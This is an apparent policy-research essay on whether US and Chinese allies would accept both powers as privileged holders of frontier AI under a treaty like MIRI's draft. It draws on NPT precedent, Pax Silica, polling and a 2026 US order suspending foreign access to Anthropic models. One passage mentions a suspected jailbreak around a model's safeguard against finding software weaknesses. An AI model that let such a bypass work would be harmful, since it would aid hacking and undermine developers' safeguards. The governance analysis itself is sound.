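# Would the partners of the United States and China accept both countries as privileged holders of frontier AI?

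## What would a two-holder AI agreement ask other states to accept?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. Training them takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and most of their developers are American or Chinese. People who want international limits on these systems therefore tend to begin with Washington and Beijing. Some propose that the two governments jointly decide what anyone may build, while all other countries agree not to develop frontier AI.

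In a two-holder agreement, the United States and China are the holders, the states that keep control of frontier AI or of the decisions about it. Every other party is a forgoing state. Many forgoing states rely on one of the two holders, their patron, for security, technology or money. An American ally might be comfortable with Washington's lead but object to a treaty that gives Beijing the same standing. A close partner of China might likewise object to giving Washington equal standing. How likely these objections are depends a good deal on the treaty's terms.

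*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft treaty so far, with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to lead to human extinction.

### Why these two, and why the others matter

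The case for starting with the United States and China rests partly on where the developers are and partly on an estimate of how long a pause would last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, and nobody knows how far that year's frontier was from superintelligence. Still, they show why a deal needs both countries and why other states would have to stop too, so those states' consent, or at least their conduct, matters.

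### The nuclear precedent

The obvious model for such an agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states and keep their arsenals: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities to confirm it.

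In return, the non-nuclear parties get access to peaceful nuclear technology and help with using it. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Each non-nuclear state is also assured that its neighbours have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, which for many of them was the more tangible benefit.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and built them too. The treaty is relevant to the AI question mainly because it gave privileged status to both rival superpowers of 1968. To join, an ally of either had to accept the other's arsenal as lawful, and bringing those allies in took hard bargaining.

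### What the MIRI draft would oblige states to do

The MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from creating artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last decades. Because nobody can predict what a system will be able to do, the draft limits the total computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or individual arithmetic steps.

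Article IV bars parties from carrying out or permitting any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are allowed under supervision. The state must report the run in advance, hand over the training code, open the data to inspection and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors representing the United States and China, present at the site, must then approve the run in writing, and either may refuse. A South Korean university, for example, would need both an American and a Chinese official to sign before it could train a model of this size. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

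Limits on computation are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so Article V requires parties to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The limit of 16 is based on the draft's training thresholds. At the low numerical precision that the draft assumes, an H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half their capacity perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. A hidden cluster of that size would need about a week for a harmless training run of 10²² FLOP and about two years for a forbidden one of 10²⁴.

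Under further articles, inspectors would track each new AI chip from fabrication to installation. States would ban the design of better AI chips and research that makes training much more efficient, because either would let a smaller, less visible cluster do what now takes a large one. To check the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists in the relevant fields and place auditors inside some organisations.

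The incentives resemble those of the NPT. Parties may keep running existing AI models and buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Most data centres would stay in place and in private hands. Application-specific work, such as work on medicine or self-driving cars, remains legal. Scher and colleagues also suggest adding security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. Only members of the governing council pay for the regular budget.

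States that stay out fare much worse. Sales to them of AI chips and chipmaking equipment carry a presumption of denial, and the commentary raises the possibility of cutting off their access to rented chips and online AI models too. Sanctions and visa bans back up these restrictions. As a last resort, Article XII would have the parties acknowledge that self-defence may justify pre-emptive action against a project heading for superintelligence.

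### The privilege that remains

None of the training limits exempts the holders. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, less than developers had already used for models near the frontier in 2025, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). American and Chinese companies would have to stop building larger models at the same time as everyone else, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. On this point the draft treats states more equally than the NPT, which let five states keep the nuclear weapons that the others renounced.

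The United States and China would keep control of the rules as the two initial members of an Executive Council that appoints the head of the technical body, sets policy and adopts the budget. The Council's active decisions need consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body proposes, including changes to the training thresholds. The Council may choose other parties to invite to its discussions, but they get no vote.

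Several of these powers would allow deep interference in the affairs of third countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Under Article VI, a transfer of chip-making equipment between two parties needs the Council's consensus, so China could block the sale of a Dutch machine to a Japanese factory, and the United States could block a sale to one of China's partners. The Council may also cap annual world production of AI chips. The American and Chinese governments receive, unfiltered, all the information the technical body collects, including inspection reports and chip registers. No other state has a right to the same access.

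The consensus rule also affects inspections, though less visibly. Any party may ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, but both Council members must approve it. Each holder could therefore block an inspection on its own soil or that of a friendly state. It could also block a formal finding that a party has broken the agreement. Smaller states would be relying on the two rivals to keep each other in compliance through the separate intelligence work that the draft encourages, and would have no part in that work themselves.

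Scher and colleagues say they modelled the Council on the nuclear regime's board of governors. The comparison makes their draft seem more inclusive than it is, since the IAEA's board has 35 member states, most of them without nuclear weapons. The draft does allow the Council to grow, and it leaves membership to negotiation. Other states might accept a Council of five or eight members more readily, but the agreement would no longer be a two-holder one.

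The holders would also keep what they have already built. Existing models would keep running in existing data centres, and the largest models and data centres are in the United States and China. A halt of several decades would preserve that lead unless the Council let other states catch up within the permitted uses. A government that agreed to forgo frontier AI could reasonably count this disadvantage as part of what it was being asked to accept.

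A looser agreement would let the two powers keep training large models under mutual supervision while the rest of the world abstained. It would be closer to the NPT and much harder for other states to accept. The MIRI draft reserves less for the holders, so states that refused it would be very unlikely to accept the looser agreement.

### Would nearly all states join?

Scher and colleagues think the partners of the United States and China would accept both as privileged holders of frontier AI. They say a coalition including both powers would likely attract nearly all other states, some reluctantly, because of the two countries' geopolitical weight and position in AI. They expect governments to support it once they understand the risks better, with benefits for those who join and economic sanctions where persuasion fails.

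A state that resists one great power can normally turn to the other for chips, money or protection. Joint American and Chinese pressure would remove that option. Few governments could hold out for long against both, especially in a field where a handful of firms supply the essential hardware.

But this claim is a prediction based on the two holders' power, and Scher and colleagues offer no evidence for it from other governments' votes or statements. In their notes on Article III, they concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and countries with large economies or armed forces would join only if the agreement suited their security and economic interests. Those are the countries most able to train a large model on their own. The prediction also assumes that both holders have already committed to a halt, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither was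 worried enough to do so.

### Tolerating, complying and recognising

Saying that a coalition would "attract" states doesn't specify what those states would do. Three different acts can be taken for acceptance, and a government may perform one without the others.

A state tolerates a holder's privilege when it lives with that privilege without agreeing that it is rightful. Most of the world now tolerates the American and Chinese lead in AI. Governments may complain and subsidise a national champion, but they don't treat the lead itself as a wrong that calls for a response.

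A state can keep within the limits out of conviction, out of fear of sanctions, or because it has no chips with which to break them. It can also comply with a treaty without joining it. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues would like a similar arrangement for AI, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips.

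A state recognises a holder when it formally accepts the holder's privilege, for instance by ratifying a treaty that grants it. Recognition does not guarantee compliance. For example, North Korea accepted the special status of the five nuclear-weapon states by joining the NPT, yet while still a party it produced plutonium that it did not declare.

A halt to dangerous training needs all states to comply for a long time, but it does not obviously need them to recognise the United States and China as privileged holders. Preventing a training run has the same safety benefit whether or not the government involved supports the Executive Council. The MIRI draft nevertheless secures compliance largely through recognition. States must consent in a single text to Chinese and American inspectors, to both countries' signatures on training runs and to their vetoes, and a state cannot ratify only the parts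 that concern its patron. Softer wording might separate compliance from recognition, but as drafted, any government that joins must recognise both holders.

That leaves a forgoing state with four possible positions.

| Position | What it would look like under an agreement like MIRI's |
|---|---|
| Accept both holders | The state ratifies, admits inspectors from both and lives with both vetoes. |
| Accept only its patron | The state follows limits that its patron sets and admits its patron's inspectors, but refuses the rival any say. |
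| Accept only the rival | The state distrusts its patron's control of AI more than the rival's, perhaps because the patron is the nearer danger to its independence. |
| Accept neither | The state stays outside, does without legal chip imports and may try to build for itself. |

If most states take the second position and accept only their own patron's privilege, the result is bloc-aligned acceptance, in which each group rejects the privilege of the other's patron. The third position, accepting only the rival's privilege, looks odd, but a government that fears abandonment or domination by its patron could take it. For a state that relies on both powers or on neither, the distinction between patron and rival means little, so its choice is whether to accept both, one or neither.

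A government's position also depends on what it is asked to do. It might tolerate both countries' leads in AI and comply with limits that both enforce, but recognise only its patron's privileged status. Japan or Pakistan could therefore be said to accept or reject the same two-holder agreement, depending on whether "accept" means tolerate, comply or recognise.

### Where the two governments stand

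Other states have not yet had to decide whether to accept such an agreement. Washington and Beijing have a dialogue about AI risks and a plan to warn each other of accidents, but neither has announced talks on anything like the MIRI draft.

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Around the time of the Washington visit, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The leaders then agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

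Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its contents on 10 November, in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. These measures concern only relations between the two countries. They set no limits on training and give third countries no role.

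On 19 November, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had said that the absence of global governance was an "enormous risk". The United States, the likelier of the two holders to lead a bloc of allies such as Canada, was therefore rejecting international rules that one of those allies was asking for.

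Trump's talks with Xi later the same day were warm but produced little in writing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China, in its account, promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI, but that the two sides announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding.

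The following day Trump went further than he had in his speech, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). No American president had come closer in words to the idea of two holders, if only because he named nobody else. He gave no details or timetable, and the phrase could mean anything from a shared testing standard to joint limits on both countries' laboratories. It also seems to conflict with his rejection of global regulation, unless he objects to other countries having a say and not to regulation itself.

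American policy towards China's AI industry was moving the other way in the same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. In the briefing on guardrails, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried that out, it would remove one of the benefits that Scher and colleagues hope will draw other states in.

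The latest American step involves no foreign governments. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety and agreed on deadlines for their controls, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). As of early December, neither had said that they would discuss a joint regime for other countries' AI there.

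## Do American allies accept American control of frontier AI, and would they accept China's?

No treaty on privileged control of frontier AI has been proposed, so the evidence about allied attitudes comes mostly from what allies do. They buy American technology, a few have rewritten their own export rules to suit Washington, and many have joined an American-led group on AI supply chains. Buying American chips shows only that allies tolerate American control. It would take much better evidence to show that they would recognize that control by formally promising to leave frontier AI to the United States.

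### Dependence on American suppliers

Most allies could not run a modern AI service for long without American companies. Their data centres mostly use Nvidia chips, and the strongest models on sale to their firms come from American laboratories. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold most of the European cloud market. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) discusses this dependence among "middle powers", advanced economies such as Japan, Canada, India and much of Europe. These countries control neither the chips nor the models, so their access to both depends on the trade and foreign policies of the great powers.

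The US government has come to see this dependence as the goal. According to Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, "American AI" once included the AI of allies who accepted commitments in order to join an American sphere. Under the second Trump administration, it means any AI that runs on American-controlled chips and models, regardless of who uses it or what they have promised.

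Dependence is therefore common but weak evidence of acceptance. Nobody has asked a Spanish hospital that rents American servers whether it approves of American control, and the Spanish government has given up nothing by allowing the rental. American companies also depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, but Europe makes little use of the leverage this gives it. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, attributes this to the lack of a cohesive European semiconductor policy, which weakens Europe's bargaining position and suits an American strategy for which a divided Europe is easier to manage.

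### Following American chip controls

The Netherlands and Japan have gone further than buying by restricting their own exports to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. American companies supply much of that equipment, but China could have bought machines from the Dutch company ASML and several Japanese firms instead. After talks in Washington in January 2023, Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines in September. The Dutch government had already withheld permission to ship ASML's most advanced machines to China after American lobbying.

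Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules on chipmaking equipment, and both presented the rules as their own national security decisions. Both gave up sales, which is better evidence that they accept American control than any purchase of chips. But the United States was pressing them. American law claims authority over some foreign-made goods that contain or depend on American technology. When the United States widened that claim over chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had comparable controls, and it did not exempt equipment made in South Korea and Taiwan. A government that tightens its own rules to avoid falling under another country's is deferring to that country, but it may not be doing so willingly.

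The chip controls are also limited as evidence that allies accept American control of frontier AI. The Dutch and the Japanese agreed to help keep advanced chips from China, but they made no promise about what they would build themselves.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to an AI alliance. According to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed its founding declaration with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, at its launch in December 2025. The Elcano Royal Institute also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders, and lists Taiwan, the European Union and Canada as guests.

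Pax Silica grew quickly and had 24 members by 25 June 2026, among them Germany, Sweden, India and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). On the same day, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. Helberg said the idea was that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The broadest AI text that Washington has put to its partners therefore calls for nearly the opposite of what a state would have to do to forgo frontier AI.

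Ten governments went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories declare that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a "shared endeavor". Sensitive technologies are goods, software, knowledge and means of production whose theft or transfer to hostile actors would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies and data networks on which AI supply chains rely. The signatories also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on subjects including the security of AI and its adoption in key sectors.

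The text sets no targets and provides for no inspections or penalties. Its firmest operational language is about cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each government to write its own. The signatories do not name China, though "hostile actors" and "non-market policies" almost certainly refer to it, among others. The American term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains, and a footnote lets other participants read it as "artificial intelligence".

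The Pax Silica signatories did not grant the United States any special standing. Their declaration refers to reducing excessive dependencies and building trusted capabilities across the participants, and it ends with the "prosperity and independence" of their peoples. India could sign it without contradicting its refusal to join the NPT, because it does not divide countries into haves and have-nots. Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, called the result "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. When the EU joined in June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) also presented cooperation as a contribution to the EU's own "tech sovereignty". Governments that intended to leave frontier AI to the United States would be unlikely to describe the agreement to their own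 citizens in these terms.

Britain was the only European state to sign in San Francisco. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU had all joined the group by June but did not sign. The gathering was a retreat for the group's founders, so the other three may simply not have been invited. The Dutch absence still matters in practice, because ASML is Dutch and its machines are among the first things anyone protecting AI supply chains would want to cover.

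Beijing objected to the declaration on political grounds. Asked about it the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the sector (VOA, 2026). China had founded an AI organisation, WAICO, four months earlier. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an exclusive small circle blockading the AI supply chain. The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country.

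### Has any ally promised to forgo frontier AI?

The San Francisco Declaration does not commit signatories to stay away from frontier AI in return for American protection, and no allied government is publicly known to have made that promise elsewhere. A confidential chip deal could contain such a promise, but a government that gave up such an important technology would normally have to explain itself to its parliament.

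The closest known bargains to a two-holder agreement are about safeguards. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, chiefly to stop chips from leaking to third countries, and expected large shipments of Nvidia chips in return. This was a real concession in exchange for something only Washington could give. But the country kept training its own models, an ambition that a two-holder agreement would require it to give up.

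There is strong evidence that American allies tolerate American control of frontier AI, fair evidence that they defer to Washington on exports to China, and no evidence that they recognize the United States as a privileged holder. An advocate of a two-holder agreement could answer that nobody has asked them to. No ally has refused, either, and governments have no reason to publish their terms before they receive a proposal.

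### The security argument for tolerance

Allies have a good reason to accept an American lead, whether or not they like American companies. Countries such as Japan and Germany already rely for their survival on nuclear weapons they do not control. If frontier AI confers a large military or cyber advantage, an ally would rather that advantage belong to the power bound by treaty to defend it. Building a rival system would be expensive, and the result might still be well behind. AI Frontiers compares middle powers in a heavily guarded AI world to NATO's nuclear allies, which receive sensitive technology under tight safeguards. To get the same treatment in AI, a country would have to make itself indispensable to its patron and show that it could prevent leaks.

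American officials have made a version of this argument. At the June meeting of Pax Silica, Helberg said the United States carefully managed the release of its most advanced models so that "friends and partners" would not come under attack. The alliances behind the argument also remain in place. NATO's 2026 summit in Ankara restated Article 5, the commitment to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. The alliance has a median favourability of 65 per cent across 13 countries, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*.

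As the title of that analysis indicates, people can like an alliance and doubt that it will work. The nuclear comparison also fails in an important way, because Article 5 obliges NATO members to assist one another after an armed attack, but not to share an AI model or keep a cloud service running. The United States has given its allies no equivalent guarantee for AI, so an ally that relied on the American lead would depend on American goodwill.

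Allied publics have come to doubt American goodwill. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026 (Wike, Silver and colleagues 2026, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*). The share of Canadians who call the United States a reliable partner fell from 83 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2026. The share of Germans who think that Washington considers the interests of countries like theirs fell from 60 per cent to 23 per cent in three years. *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (Axios 2026) reports that the share who see the United States as reliable has also fallen since 2022, by more than 40 points in Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany and by more than 30 in France, Spain, Italy and Britain. A majority of Japanese still regard the United States as reliable, though the share fell from 76 to 59 per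 cent.

Polls about reliability are a weak guide to what governments will do. Defence ministries in all these countries still plan with the Americans, and opinion recovered after earlier slumps, such as the one after the invasion of Iraq. But an arrangement meant to last for decades has to survive several such slumps, and a government might not want to give up its own AI programme during one.

### When Washington switched off a model

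On 12 June 2026 the allies saw what American control could mean in practice. The US government directed Anthropic, the San Francisco laboratory that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, was a model for general users with safeguards against dangerous uses such as hacking. Mythos 5, a more restricted product, was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

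Anthropic responded by disabling the two models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The rules had previously covered chips and the tools to make them. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software faced an immediate problem, because an automated request can count as an export if a foreign employee triggered it.

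Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw and disagreed that this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The dispute also had a domestic background, as Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the order as a matter of security for American forces and for "international partners and allies", and signed off with "America First. Always."

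Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called the order a reversal, which it was for a government that had been promoting American AI abroad. The order made no exception for allies, so a British bank lost access on the same terms as a Chinese one. When The National asked about the restrictions at the Pax Silica event later that month, a State Department representative replied that ensuring American dominance and protecting critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding".

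The importance of this case is easy to overstate. The order concerned a suspected flaw, American customers lost the models as well, and the EU joined Pax Silica only 13 days later. European governments evidently thought the access they stood to gain was worth the risk. But the case bears directly on the security argument, which assumes that allies can use their patron's capability when they need it. Here they lost access in one evening, over a dispute in which no ally was involved.

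The United States had already favoured some allies over others in its rules on access to AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its "diffusion framework", which gave 18 countries and territories almost free access to advanced chips and set limits for most others. The 18 did not include Poland, Greece, Portugal or the Baltic states, all of which are NATO members. The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May, before companies had to comply with it, but a Polish official planning a national data centre would probably still remember that Poland had been left out.

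### Allies building their own

Many allied governments have concluded that they should rely less on the United States. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to develop national models, aiming for 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading systems. By June 2026 the Commission had adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package, including a second Chips Act meant to strengthen Europe's semiconductor supply chains.

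These plans conflict with any agreement like the MIRI draft. Under that draft's assumptions about chip performance, a gigafactory of 100,000 H100-class chips at half capacity would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. The EU would have to let American and Chinese officials decide what such a facility could be used to train. The conflict would be just as serious if only Washington asked for that control.

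Sovereign AI programmes still depend on the United States because they mostly run on Nvidia chips. South Korea's plans, for example, rely on an October 2025 agreement for Nvidia to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and large companies. The United States could slow such programmes by withholding hardware, and might not need anyone's consent. Allied governments know this and still fund the programmes. Their spending is stronger evidence of what they would refuse to give up than signing Pax Silica is of what they accept.

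Heavy American restrictions could also push allies towards Chinese products. AI Frontiers considers a future in which the United States restricts its best models while China, roughly six months behind, spreads cheap and often open ones. Middle powers would then have to choose between costly access to American frontier models and an easier arrangement with China. Choosing cheap Chinese software would make the American privilege harder to defend at home, though it would not mean recognising a Chinese right to govern AI.

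### Whom do allied publics trust to regulate AI?

The best comparative evidence on attitudes to both powers comes from another Pew survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. It asked how much trust they had in the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure.

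Across the 25 countries, a median of 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country, 53 per cent in the EU, 37 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in China. The differences between countries matter more here than the medians, so the table gives figures for selected countries.

| Per cent with a lot of trust or some trust, 2025 | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
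| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Australia | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
| Israel | 72 | 54 | 70 | 22 |
| Canada | 64 | 57 | 33 | 17 |
| Britain | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 |
| Italy | 37 | 42 | 32 | 33 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 |
| Turkey | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
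| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |

In 11 of the 15 NATO members and Pacific allies in the survey, a majority distrusted the United States on AI. Only Hungary and South Korea had majorities that trusted it. Most people in South Korea, and in Israel, which is not one of the 15, trusted the United States and distrusted China, as they would if acceptance followed the blocs. Few Japanese trusted China, but only 41 per cent trusted the United States, and 27 per cent were not sure about it.

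People in France, Spain, Greece and Italy rated their trust in the United States and China to regulate AI within four points of each other, both low, and Turks trusted China more. Many people in these countries seem closer to accepting neither country as a holder than to accepting only the United States. A two-holder agreement would give them the two regulators they trust least, and the EU, which they trust more, would have no vote.

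Governments can act against public opinion, and opinion on this subject is not firm. Trust in the United States divides along party lines in many countries. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the right trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 15 per cent of those on the left, so after an election the governing party's voters could view a treaty differently. In 19 countries, young people trust China more than older people do. In Spain, 54 per cent of adults under 35 trusted it, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Trusting a country to regulate AI is also different from accepting its control of frontier AI. People may think that Washington would regulate AI badly and still prefer that it alone should have the strongest systems.

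Some countries on good terms with Beijing come closest to trusting both powers. Majorities in Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria trusted both the United States and China, and in South Africa 57 per cent trusted China and 50 per cent trusted the United States. None of the four is allied with either power the way Japan is with the United States, and they have less to fear from either.

In 2026 Pew Research Center put the same questions to 13,696 adults in 12 other countries, most of them middle-income. A median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU (*Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026). China's rise from 27 to 43 per cent does not show a trend, because the two surveys covered different countries. Pakistan, Bangladesh, Malaysia and Sri Lanka were among those that trusted China most. The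 Philippines, an American treaty ally with a maritime dispute with China, was the only country where the United States came first. Thailand, also an ally but without such a dispute, trusted the two powers and the EU about equally.

Nobody has repeated the AI question in Japan, South Korea, Australia or Europe since the spring of 2025, and general views have shifted since then. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Miner, 2026) reports that China now has a better image than the United States in most of the countries Pew surveyed. In both years, people who viewed a power favourably were more likely to trust it on AI, so the American lead over China in trust on AI may have narrowed among allies. It may equally have held up where fear of China is strongest.

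### What recognising China would cost

Under the MIRI draft, recognising China would mean accepting its inspectors, its vetoes and its access to every chip register. Allies' treatment of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model became popular worldwide in January 2025, gives some idea of how they would see this. Several restricted its app within weeks, mainly because it sent users' data to servers in China. Those data were chat logs, whereas the registers would show where every large cluster was and who was using it.

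The restrictions on DeepSeek show that allied governments distrust Chinese handling of data. These governments would probably also distrust a Chinese share in AI governance, but the restrictions are limited evidence of this. They mostly cover the app, leaving companies free to run DeepSeek's published models on their own machines, and privacy regulators have acted against American firms too.

**Taiwan** would lose the most. Beijing claims the island and objects to its membership of bodies open to states. Taiwan had barred government agencies from using DeepSeek by early February 2025, citing information security, and in March President Lai Ching-te called China a "foreign hostile force" under Taiwan's law against infiltration. A treaty that gave China a veto over equipment for TSMC's factories and full information on their output would give Beijing authority over the industry that most makes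 other countries care about Taiwan's fate. As a member of the Executive Council, China could also block any invitation to Taiwan to take part in the Council's discussions. Taiwan's status has already been an issue in Pax Silica, though a less serious one, since Taiwan began there as a guest and is not among the ten signatories in San Francisco. Taipei could observe the treaty's limits without joining, as it does with the NPT, but this would still require an inspector acceptable to both Taipei and Beijing.

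**Japan** has a territorial dispute with China over the Senkaku islands, and its 2022 national security strategy calls China "the greatest strategic challenge". After Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, Beijing advised its citizens against travelling to Japan and stopped imports of Japanese seafood. A veto over equipment transfers would give China a legal way to put pressure on Japan, in addition to these economic ones. Japan responded cautiously to DeepSeek, however. Its digital minister urged officials to avoid the app but did not impose a general ban. Japan has also accepted a Chinese privilege by treaty before, when it ratified the NPT, which recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state.

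**South Korea** has more reason to keep both powers content. China is its largest trading partner and has influence over North Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory-chip factories in China, and since the end of 2025 they have needed yearly American licences to equip them. Seoul might value an agreement that made the two powers set their chip policies jointly, so that its companies were not caught between them. The risk is that China would use its position against South Korea, as it did after 2016, when it restricted tourism and South Korean businesses because Seoul had agreed to host an American missile-defence system. South Korea's treatment of DeepSeek was correspondingly flexible. The privacy regulator suspended new downloads in February 2025 for violations of data law and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its practices.

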